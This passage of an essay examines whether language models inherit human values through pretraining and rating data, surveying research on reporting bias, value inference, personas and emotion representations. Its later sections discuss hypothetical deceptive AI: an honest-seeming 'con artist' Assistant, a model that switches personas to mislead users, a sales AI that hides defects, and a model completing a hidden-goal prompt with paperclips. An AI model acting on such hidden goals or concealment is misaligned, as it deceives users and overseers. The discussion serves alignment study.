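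The two kinds of reward model disagree only partly, however. Both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers (5 to 0 for Gemma and about 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama). A shared human leaning could explain this similarity, and the choice of training text or method could explain the differences. One-word answers are also a crude measure of values, although the researchers found the same pattern across many wordings.

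### What ratings may take away

People do many things they wouldn't recommend to others, such as bluffing, holding grudges and turning down good offers out of spite. Human writing contains plenty of this behaviour, but raters probably don't reward it much.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predict what people do in games. They compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a post-trained one from the same developer, on 10,050 real decisions. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that shrinks every round. In another, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, however bad the product. The researchers gave each model the history of a game and compared the probabilities it assigned to the player's next move with what the player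 did.

| Situation | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same thing happened within the longer games. In the opening round of bargaining, post-trained models predicted better than base models in 61 of 93 comparisons, but from the second round on, base models did better in 82 of 86.

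The prompt format doesn't explain the result, since base models still won about five times as often when both models received the same plain text. A prompt that cast the player as selfish didn't remove their advantage either, as base models won 100 of those comparisons and lost 6.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict behaviour that people approve of, at the expense of behaviour such as retaliation and reciprocity. Repaying favours and punishing cheats are among the social dispositions that evolutionary theorists most often attribute to natural selection. If both claims are right, text passed on the effects of an evolved disposition and ratings removed some of them.

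The results from one-round games don't fully fit this explanation. Post-trained models were closer than base models to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. But in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which raters don't usually approve of. Post-training may have taught the models textbook answers as well as behavior that raters like. Many of the developers' methods also go beyond ratings, so we can't tell from the study which part of post-training was responsible.

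*Coopshift* (2026) separates the training stages better, and it examines how models play rather than how they predict people. It compares models trained only to imitate examples with versions that also had preference training and similar methods. In three games about shared resources or volunteering, the further-trained models cooperated more when they played once but less when they played repeatedly. In other games, the direction of the change varied by model family. So preference training can make a model more or less cooperative, and the effect can depend on whether the model has a history with its partners.

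The Cosmos Institute cites Shapira and colleagues' result in support of its suggestion that pretraining preserves a wide range of human strategies and post-training pulls the model towards the more principled ones. That is a fair reading, and the shift may be an improvement for an assistant, since few users want one that holds grudges. But it also means that which of these strategies the assistant keeps depends on the raters' standards and the developer's methods as well as on the pretraining text.

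### Adult tastes and innate drives

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes denies that raters' choices closely reflect their innate drives. If they did, ratings might still pass on evolved priors. He suspects, for example, that the innate drive behind laughter involves hormone levels and signalling pathways in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. An adult's sense of humour is very different because it has developed over decades of hearing jokes and spending time with other people. A rater who picks the funnier of two answers therefore gives the reward model information about their sense of humour but hardly any about the innate drive.

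The point matters to Byrnes because he thinks drives are the main reason people become kind. He finds it nearly as odd to credit parents with producing kind adults as with giving their children four-chambered hearts. If that is right, ratings sample the preferences those drives have produced so far in adults of a particular place and time. People's drives will help form new preferences as circumstances change, but a reward model trained on last year's ratings will keep rewarding the old ones.

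The best reply to Byrnes is that designers may prefer adults' preferences to innate drives. Innate drives include hunger and a good deal of selfishness, which an assistant doesn't need, and adults have had years to reflect on theirs. On this view, ratings are useful because they come from people who have already done that learning. Byrnes says he might even agree that ratings capture adults' preferences well, and he objects only to describing the result as a copy of the innate drives.

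The reply works for an assistant whose developers keep collecting new ratings, but less well for a system that must judge things nobody has rated, because adult preferences are a poor guide to how people would come to feel about something entirely new. The reply also changes the argument. If adult preferences are better than the drives they grew out of, designers don't need ratings to pass on evolved priors, and it would be misleading to credit inheritance for good results.

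### The same choices, opposite values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even a perfect record of a person's choices can't reveal what they value unless the observer assumes something about how they turn values into choices.

Suppose a rater compares an answer that admits a mistake (A) with one that hides it (B), and chooses A. At least three accounts fit:

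| Value of A | Value of B | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the answer with the higher value |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the answer with the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | Takes A regardless of value |

All three raters choose A. The sensible one values honesty, the perverse one values concealment but always acts against that value, and the indifferent one values nothing.

The proof generalizes this trick. Call the person's values R and their way of choosing p, so that p(R) is their behaviour. For any p there is a reversed version, −p, which does with any set of values what p would do with the opposite set. By definition, then,

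−p(−R) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel in every situation, however many choices an observer records, even if people choose somewhat randomly. If a sensible rater picks A 75% of the time because its score is 1.10 higher, a perverse rater will also pick it 75% of the time if its score is 1.10 lower. Both accounts give every choice the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the choices don't change the odds between them.

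When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person's values and way of choosing. Inserting two minus signs turns a sensible account into a perverse one and barely lengthens the program. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer a set of values over its opposite.

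Preferring the simplest account may favour the wrong answer. An accurate account of a real person has to separate their values from their mistakes, which are complicated. In one experiment the researchers cite, an irrelevant number influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account would have to include the reason for that difference. An account on which people value nothing, or on which everything they do is exactly what they wanted, needs only a description of their behaviour. The researchers argue that simplicity may favour the wrong answer, but they don't prove it. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent one in which the true account is very short.

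A tie like this would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the two researchers, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions and points out that anyone could use either theory. But an AI system that acts on people's values would do opposite things depending on which account it adopted.

Hardly anyone is perverse in the way the table describes, but ordinary differences in belief can create the same ambiguity. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob has been betting confidently, which suggests he might have the only hand that would beat hers. She calls. She might want the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better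 hand. These two goals are opposites here, but a rational Alice could call for either reason.

Designers face a similar problem whenever they try to remove a bias from ratings. Zhang and colleagues separate "true usefulness" from raters' liking for familiar text, but the ratings don't show how much each contributes, so the researchers had to decide that correctness was a good measure of usefulness. In a lullaby, by contrast, familiarity may be a large part of what people value.

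### Can text break the tie?

Human writing also contains people's statements about what they value and regret. Someone who writes "I only picked it because it was longer" seems to tell a model directly that the choice was a mistake.

The proof still applies to these statements, because writing is behaviour. A perverse author with the opposite values would write the same sentences. To treat the sentences as evidence, a system has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they regard the need for one as an instance of David Hume's point that what ought to be can't be derived from facts alone.

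People's reports also vary in ways that have little to do with their values. The order of the questions can change their answers, and most people notice other people's biases more easily than their own. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a classic gambling puzzle, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

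A better version of the reply starts from how much people agree. Most readers would reject the perverse account of the honest rater at once, and Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as a sign that humans share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Novels, court reports and advice columns contain millions of judgments based on those assumptions. A language model trained on them can predict that people will call one choice a slip and another a sign of character, without having to work out anyone's values from choices alone.

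That description of what text supplies seems right to me, and it makes the perverse account much less worrying in practice. But designers still have to decide that the system should rely on what people would say, and that decision is an explicit prior, though a short and reasonable one. It is easy to make where nearly everyone agrees, but harder where people disagree about whether a preference is a bias, as they might about a taste for familiar stories.

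### Learning biases or assuming them

If designers must assume something about how people err, they can either spell out the errors or assume as little as possible and let a system learn the rest. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues compared these options in small simulated worlds. They programmed agents with known biases, such as caring too little about the future, and had a neural network infer each agent's goals from its behaviour. They knew the true goals, so they could check the network's inferences.

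The network learned the agent's way of planning along with its goals, but only with help. In one version it was given the goals for a few tasks, and in another its training started from the assumption that the agent was close to rational. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But a network can only approximate planning, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The researchers concluded that, for now, systems would do best by combining data with known facts about human biases. Networks have improved a lot since then, so the loss may now be smaller, but a starting assumption is still needed.

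Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues tried building in a specific theory of human judgment in their 2024 paper *KTO*. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional gain matters less than the one before. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, without any pairs. It sets

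value of a good answer = σ(β(r − z))

value of a bad answer = σ(β(z − r))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), r is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become during training, and z is an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. Training tries to raise these values. Once a good answer is far above the reference point z, making it still more probable adds very little.

In models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat methods that learn from pairs, even though a single label contains less information than a comparison. This is decent evidence that a built-in assumption about people can make up for less informative data. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory itself, because the default settings weight gains and losses equally, which leaves out loss aversion, the theory's best-known part.

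Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that DPO and similar methods already contain assumptions of this kind, and that no single objective is best in every setting. *SimPO*, a 2024 paper by Yu Meng and colleagues, later found that KTO scored below DPO on a benchmark where a language model judges the answers. Scores on such benchmarks depend on the judge's preferences, including its biases, so neither result shows which objective comes closer to what people value.

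## What writing and ratings leave unsaid

A model learns about people's values from what they write and what they choose, but people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. They have no need to mention an innate preference that nearly everyone shares, so text might convey evolved evaluative priors especially poorly.

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared nearly five times as often as "hugged", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". "Inhaled" appeared almost six times as often as "exhaled", although people presumably do both equally often. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the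 text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can get. Suppose that in one year the people of a town do 10,000 kind things and 10 cruel ones. They write about one kind act in a thousand, which gives 10 mentions, and about half of the cruel ones, which gives 5. In general,

ratio in print = ratio in life × (chance that people mention a kind act / chance that they mention a cruel one)

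which here is 1,000 × (0.001 / 0.5) = 2. Kindness outnumbers cruelty by 1,000 to 1 in the town but only by 2 to 1 in its writing. A model that took the writing at face value would expect a third of these acts to be cruel. Anyone who knew the two chances could undo the distortion, but the mentions alone don't reveal them.

But the model wouldn't necessarily learn the wrong values. If all five reports of cruelty condemn it, the model can learn that people condemn cruelty while badly overestimating how much of it there is. The objection succeeds only if people leave out their evaluations as well as the events.

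Gordon and Van Durme suggest that some basic knowledge never gets into text because it is innate or because people learn it before they can talk. One of their examples, that people act to get food or pleasure and to avoid suffering, is very close to an evolved evaluative prior. But they also suggest that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire, for example, will mention the homes it destroyed but probably not the chipmunks it killed. Evaluations concern things people care about, so they may get into text more easily than facts such as people having spleens.

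Text could be missing facts too obvious to mention, what it is like to have a body, norms people follow but can't put into words, and the views of people who write little or aren't asked to rate answers. The evidence differs a lot from one to the next.

### Facts too obvious to mention

Much of the early research was about colour. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention an object's colour less often if it has one typical colour than if it comes in several, and that the colours they do mention match the real ones less well. Language models of the time tended to make this worse. But *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3, on the typical colours of objects and concluded that scale could overcome some kinds of reporting bias without any images. *Event knowledge in large language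 models* (2022) still gave reporting bias as a reason models struggled to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

All of that is now out of date. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported how models did on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Some are about gravity, or about objects still existing when nobody can see them. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. Even so, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across four closely related questions. Visual perception accounted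 for 73% of all wrong answers.

The leading models have learned most of the obvious facts that a written question can test, although they aren't fully reliable. One reason is probably that people imply what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Gordon and Van Durme recommended looking for sentences like these in 2013, when programs used hand-written rules to extract facts from text. A model that predicts the next word can learn these facts without such rules, because they help it predict phrases like "but it didn't break."

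### Taste, touch and movement

Bodily experience is harder to recover from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from thousands of people. Some scales covered general features such as valence, excitement and size. Others measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

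On valence, GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. For actions with the foot or leg, an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. The researchers also checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another:

| Type of feature | Scales | Comparisons (four models on each scale) | No sign that the model agreed less |
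|---|---|---|---|
| General, including valence | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 5 | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and motor successes. Its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on features that correlate with vision in people's ratings, and the strength of that correlation explained about 70% of the variation in how much it improved. The same pattern was weaker for Google's models, at 26%. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI hasn't published, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement.

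They seem especially unlikely to explain taste. People's ratings of how much they taste a thing had almost no correlation with their ratings of how much they see it. Yet GPT-4's taste ratings were about as close to people's as people's were to one another, while GPT-3.5's had been far off. A better model can apparently learn more about taste from much the same sort of material. In a commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise the related question of how much sensory experience language already contains.

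The most important result for the inheritance argument is that models picked up valence so well. A model can learn that people dislike vomiting without knowing which muscles they use to do it. But rating a single word is an easy test of this, and it doesn't show whether a model can compare two mild discomforts. Base models did poorly when they had to choose the more pleasant of two experiences in Alizadeh and colleagues' benchmark.

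It also doesn't show whether the model will think of feelings when nobody asks about them. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each, as psychologists had done with people. The models named more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. When the researchers compared which words prompted which kinds of answer, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, whereas two groups of people would have reached about 0.97. Bigger models weren't reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

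When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate words on given scales, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level. The models therefore had most of the information but didn't bring it up as people do. An assistant with this tendency might help plan the closure of a village school, cover the budget and bus routes thoroughly, and mention the children's distress only if asked. This example is speculative, because listing associations is very different from planning. The main results all come from post-trained models, although the researchers report that neither post-training nor the prompt's wording explains the gap.

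### Skills that children have early

Babies can tell shapes apart and follow moving objects within months of birth, long before anyone could explain to them how. If models get most of what they know from language, they should be weak at these tasks, and several tests from 2026 suggest they are.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following one line through a tangle. In January the best model scored 49.7% and adults scored 94.1%. In a pilot study, that model also scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had taken in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Models did well at vocabulary, sentences and arithmetic, but all of them scored close to chance when they had to recognize a rotated shape. Even where models did well, their strengths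 differed from the children's, with children relatively better at addition and models at fractions.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, chosen because people can solve them, and the best of eight models got 65.6% with three tries per question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text.

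The pattern fits the objection, but reporting bias may not be the cause. These models have seen huge numbers of images, so the cause could be how they process pictures, with little connection to what the text omits. The tests also measure skills, such as tracing a line through a tangle, rather than preferences, so their connection with values is indirect. For example, a household robot may have learned from text that pain is bad, but that won't help if it fails to notice someone wincing.

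### Rules that people can't state

People also follow norms they can't explain. In *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many students said this was wrong because of the risk to a child or the harm to the siblings. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both, they often admitted they had no reason but still called it wrong. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that many people don't believe the story's assurance that nobody gets hurt. If so, they do have a reason, and true dumbfounding may be rare.

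There is better evidence that people use rules they can't state. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser asked people to compare pairs of dilemmas and then explain their answers. People tended to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful failures to act, and most could give that as their reason. They also tended to judge it worse to harm someone as a means to a goal than as a side effect, but far fewer could identify that difference.

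A model can learn a rule that nobody states, however, just as a child learns grammar without a grammar book. Complaints and gossip often imply norms without spelling them out. "He ate the whole cake and didn't even offer her a slice" makes sense only to someone who thinks he should have offered. Laws set out in detail what counts as an accident, and novels describe the motives that real people hide. Fiction also covers norms that people rarely break. An aversion to incest is among the more plausible evolved priors, and although few people could give a justification for it that would satisfy Haidt, writers have been horrifying audiences with incest since Sophocles.

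Each of these clues may be weak, but there are a lot of them. Suppose that nobody ever states a certain rule, and that each relevant complaint is only 1.2 times as likely if people follow the rule as if they don't. After one complaint, a learner who started with even odds would favour the rule by 1.2 to 1. After 50 independent complaints, the odds would be

1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100 to 1

A large corpus can contain thousands of complaints about a single common norm, and many remain even when copies of the same anecdote count only once.

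Yu and colleagues found that base models already distinguish several kinds of moral concern, which we would expect if this sort of inference works. They also cite a theory that people use language to start, maintain and revise their norms. If that is right, a norm that matters to a community will probably leave some trace in its conversation.

Inference from clues fails if every sentence in the corpus is equally likely with or without the rule, because each sentence's ratio is then 1 and the product stays 1 however many sentences there are. This is most likely to happen when two rules give the same answer in every case that people write about. For example, "don't use people as a means" and "don't push people" give the same answer until someone describes harm at a distance. Philosophers have deliberately described many such cases, so this pair probably isn't a problem for today's models, though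 a rule that no philosopher has noticed might be.

Learning that a rule exists is also easier than learning how much it matters. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same dilemmas. Both preferred harm by inaction to harm by action, but the chatbots' preference was stronger. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the model may have learned the preference at human strength from text before this later training exaggerated it.

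Ratings should in principle pass on tacit norms well, because a rater can prefer the less creepy of two answers without being able to say what makes the other creepy. But developers have to show raters pairs of answers that differ in creepiness, and a choice alone doesn't show which value the rater acted on.

### People who seldom write or rate

Inference cannot recover the views of someone who left no trace. The arithmetic for kind and cruel acts also applies to people. Suppose that 80% of a population holds a norm, but the other 20% write 20 times as much per person. The majority's norm will then appear in 80 / (80 + 400), or about 17%, of what the population writes.

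For their 2023 paper *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari and colleagues had a GPT model answer questions from the World Values Survey many times and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70. The researchers describe the model as psychologically WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The model is old, but Yu and colleagues cite more recent work suggesting that training on several languages doesn't necessarily remove the skew.

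An evolved preference that all humans share probably appears in anyone's writing. But a learner trained mostly on one kind of author has little to compare that writing with, so it can't easily distinguish what all humans share from what educated Americans share. It may then apply a local norm to everybody as confidently as it applies a dislike of pain.

Ratings also underrepresent some topics and some people. For *Value Imprint* (2024), Ike Obi and colleagues drew up a list of human values from work in philosophy and ethics, labelled 6,501 preferences by hand, and trained a classifier to label the rest of three public datasets. Values connected with information, such as knowledge and wisdom, were the most common in all three. Well-being, justice, and human and animal rights were among the least common.

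The raters may still have cared about justice. One of the datasets consists of answers to factual questions, where justice seldom comes up, and GPT-4 generated much of another. But if few comparisons depend on justice, the reward model learns little about it from raters and relies on its base model instead. Christian and colleagues found that base models differ in their priorities, so the choice of base model may matter most for values that the ratings rarely cover.

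Newer datasets include a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate the replies. They recorded who gave each rating, which most earlier datasets didn't, and showed that different groups of raters would favour different models. But nearly all the conversations were in English, and the participants were people who take online surveys.

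*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, shows that recruiting more varied raters isn't enough. They surveyed about 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that people's preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. If all the answers express similar values, a rater with different ones can only pick the least bad, and the reward model never learns what they would have liked. The researchers therefore generated answers that deliberately differed in their values and used them to collect nearly 200,000 comparisons. The resulting dataset includes people whom older datasets left out and offers them a wider range of values to choose from, but developers still have to decide how to combine conflicting ratings.

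Infants can't write or rate text, so they will remain absent from every such dataset, even though the argument's first premise relies heavily on evidence from them. Their parents, however, write at length about what babies spit out and what makes them cry. A community with few writers and few visitors has no comparable record, and its norms may reach a model only through an outsider's account, if at all.

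## From representing values to acting on them

People's dislike of bitterness makes them both judge a bitter drink to be bad and put it down. A language model can learn the judgment from text, but something else has to connect that judgment to the model's behavior.

Imagine an AI system that sells used cars and has to decide whether to mention a car's worn brakes. It scores each plan by

score = expected commission + w × expected effect on the customer

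where w is the weight it gives to the customer. If it mentions the brakes, it expects to earn 30 and the customer loses nothing. If it keeps quiet, it expects to earn 80 and the customer loses 60. Keeping quiet scores 80 − 60w, so the system will mention the brakes only if w is above about 0.83. With w at zero it would keep quiet even if it knew exactly what the customer stood to lose and that nearly everyone would condemn it. It might even use that knowledge to change the subject when the customer asked about stopping distances.

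One way to test whether the customer's losses affect the system's choices is to change its estimate of them and see whether it acts differently. With w at 1, the system mentions the brakes if it predicts that the customer will lose 60, but not if it predicts a loss of 20. With w at zero, it doesn't mention them in either case. But the test can mislead, because a system that gives weight only to commissions will also respond to customers' losses if it predicts that unhappy customers will demand refunds.

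### What GPT-4's answers showed

People who worry about AI argued at length about this distinction in 2023. The argument concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had warned for years that aligning a powerful AI would be extremely hard. Some of their best-known illustrations involve wishes that go wrong. In one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, you wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true whether or not she survives. In a 2017 talk, his colleague Nate Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

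In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished between an AI understanding human values, giving people a usable way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and caring about those values. Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values. But he thought its researchers had also expected it to be hard to get a usable way to tell good outcomes from bad. In his view, GPT-4 already provided one, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgment about as good as an average person's. He said explicitly that he wasn't arguing that GPT-4 cared about human values.

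Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which answers people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting values into a system's preferences, which a good predictive model didn't do. Another critic pointed out that a very short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and that nobody thinks this solves much of the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can use what it has learned about human values while it works.

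One commenter asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them, and what evidence would show the difference. Nobody offered a good test. Another commenter thought that current models did care about people's preferences to some extent, and that the important question was whether they would keep doing so under much more pressure.

Barnett was largely right about the second of his three things. If the purpose of an explicit prior is to give a machine a definition of a good outcome, text and ratings now supply a rough one, so nobody needs to write one by hand. But in the used-car example, that definition only specifies what the customer loses and doesn't set w.

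Looking back a year later, Barnett put more weight on how models behave. He wrote that language models usually do what their users mean and don't follow instructions so literally that the results are disastrous. This is better evidence than answers to ethical questions because it shows how a model acts on a request. But the evidence comes mostly from ordinary requests, where a system that cared about its users would behave the same way as one that merely found it useful to please them.

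### Expecting and wanting

Byrnes thinks that language models and people come to behave in human ways by very different mechanisms. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he points out that our brains predict sounds and images when we watch someone speak, but send commands to our mouths when we speak. A prediction of how a voice will sound doesn't translate directly into the commands that would produce that sound. So people don't automatically copy what they have learned to predict. They imitate others when they want to, and they often don't want to.

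A pretrained model's prediction of the next word is also its output, so it imitates human text without any desire to. In a brain, Byrnes says, expecting something and wanting it are separate parts of the algorithm. In a language model, it is hard to say how expecting the next word to be "yes" would differ from wanting it to be "yes". He grants that training on ratings changes this somewhat, but thinks most of a model's behavioural tendencies still come from pretraining.

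Byrnes raises this to show that lessons from language models may not carry over to other kinds of AI. For language models, it partly supports the inheritance argument. A system that outputs what it expects doesn't need a separate motive to turn its representation of a kind person into kind words. If the text so far suggests that a kind person is speaking, the model will continue it kindly. But it will continue a cruel person's speech just as faithfully, so its conduct depends on whose words it is predicting.

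### The character that answers

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an account of which learned values an AI assistant acts on. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they say the idea predates their paper. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate an enormous number of characters, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. On this account, a value the model has learned about affects what an AI assistant does if it is one of the Assistant's values.

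Marks and colleagues discuss a version of the theory in which post-training works roughly like Bayes' rule. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose that a base model starts with three possibilities, and that developers train it on patient, honest answers:

| Possible Assistant | Probability at the start | Chance of giving such an answer | Probability after one example | After ten |
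|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and honest | 60% | 90% | 82% | 86% |
| Sarcastic | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Con artist who acts honest | 10% | 90% | 14% | 14% |

Ten examples eliminate the sarcastic character, but they don't distinguish the honest one from the con artist, who would have given the same answers. The odds between those two stay at 6 to 1, as they were after pretraining, and even a million more examples wouldn't change them unless some came from a situation in which the con artist would behave differently.

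This sharpens the Cosmos Institute's worry about the actor who plays saints and villains equally well. Post-training can select a character who behaves like a saint, but that character could also be a villain who plays a saint well. How likely the model is to treat the character as a villain depends on its training data. Most human writing makes this less likely, because people in it who have been patient with strangers for years are not secretly plotting. But in fiction about AI, helpful machines often turn out to be plotting, and the Assistant is an AI. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the phrase with making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training had encouraged that goal. They recommend adding stories about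 admirable AIs to the training data, and cite work in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to pretraining led to a better-behaved assistant.

They also take seriously the possibility that something other than the Assistant controls the model's behavior. At one extreme, the model itself has alien goals and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might answer most questions as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Users would be misled even though neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice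 is never asked.

There is decent evidence that the Assistant draws on human characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as if it were human. The craving for sugar is one of the least controversial evolved preferences, and here the model has inherited the way people talk about it without having the appetite. An earlier Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers have also found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent people who resemble an assistant, such as helpful professionals.

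One experiment suggests that post-training does more than select a character for the model to play. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant must work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice. If it lands tails, the Assistant must write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it tended to predict the result that would give the Assistant its preferred task. The base model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

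The Assistant's preferences have no effect on the coin, so the base model's answer is the accurate one. After post-training, those preferences affected the model's prediction anyway. That could mean that the model itself has acquired the preferences, that it has come to expect stories in which things go well for the Assistant, or that the character's traits now affect everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which explanation is right. Under all three, the preference has started to influence outputs that aren't the Assistant's own words, an effect that was absent in the base model.

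### Finding 171 emotions

People's evaluations lead them to act largely through emotion. The most detailed study of whether something similar happens in a language model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models when they began.

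They started with a list of 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations. They then ran the 1,200 stories for each emotion through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear. To get each emotion's vector, they took the average for that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, the same kind of calculation as in the work on moral foundations. They also removed patterns that accounted for much of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, because those had nothing to do with feelings.

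To check that the vectors responded to meaning, the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose from safe to life-threatening. The structure of the vectors also resembled that of human emotion ratings. The main dimension along which they varied ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position on this dimension had a correlation of 0.81 with rated pleasantness, and position on the next dimension had a correlation of 0.66 with rated intensity.

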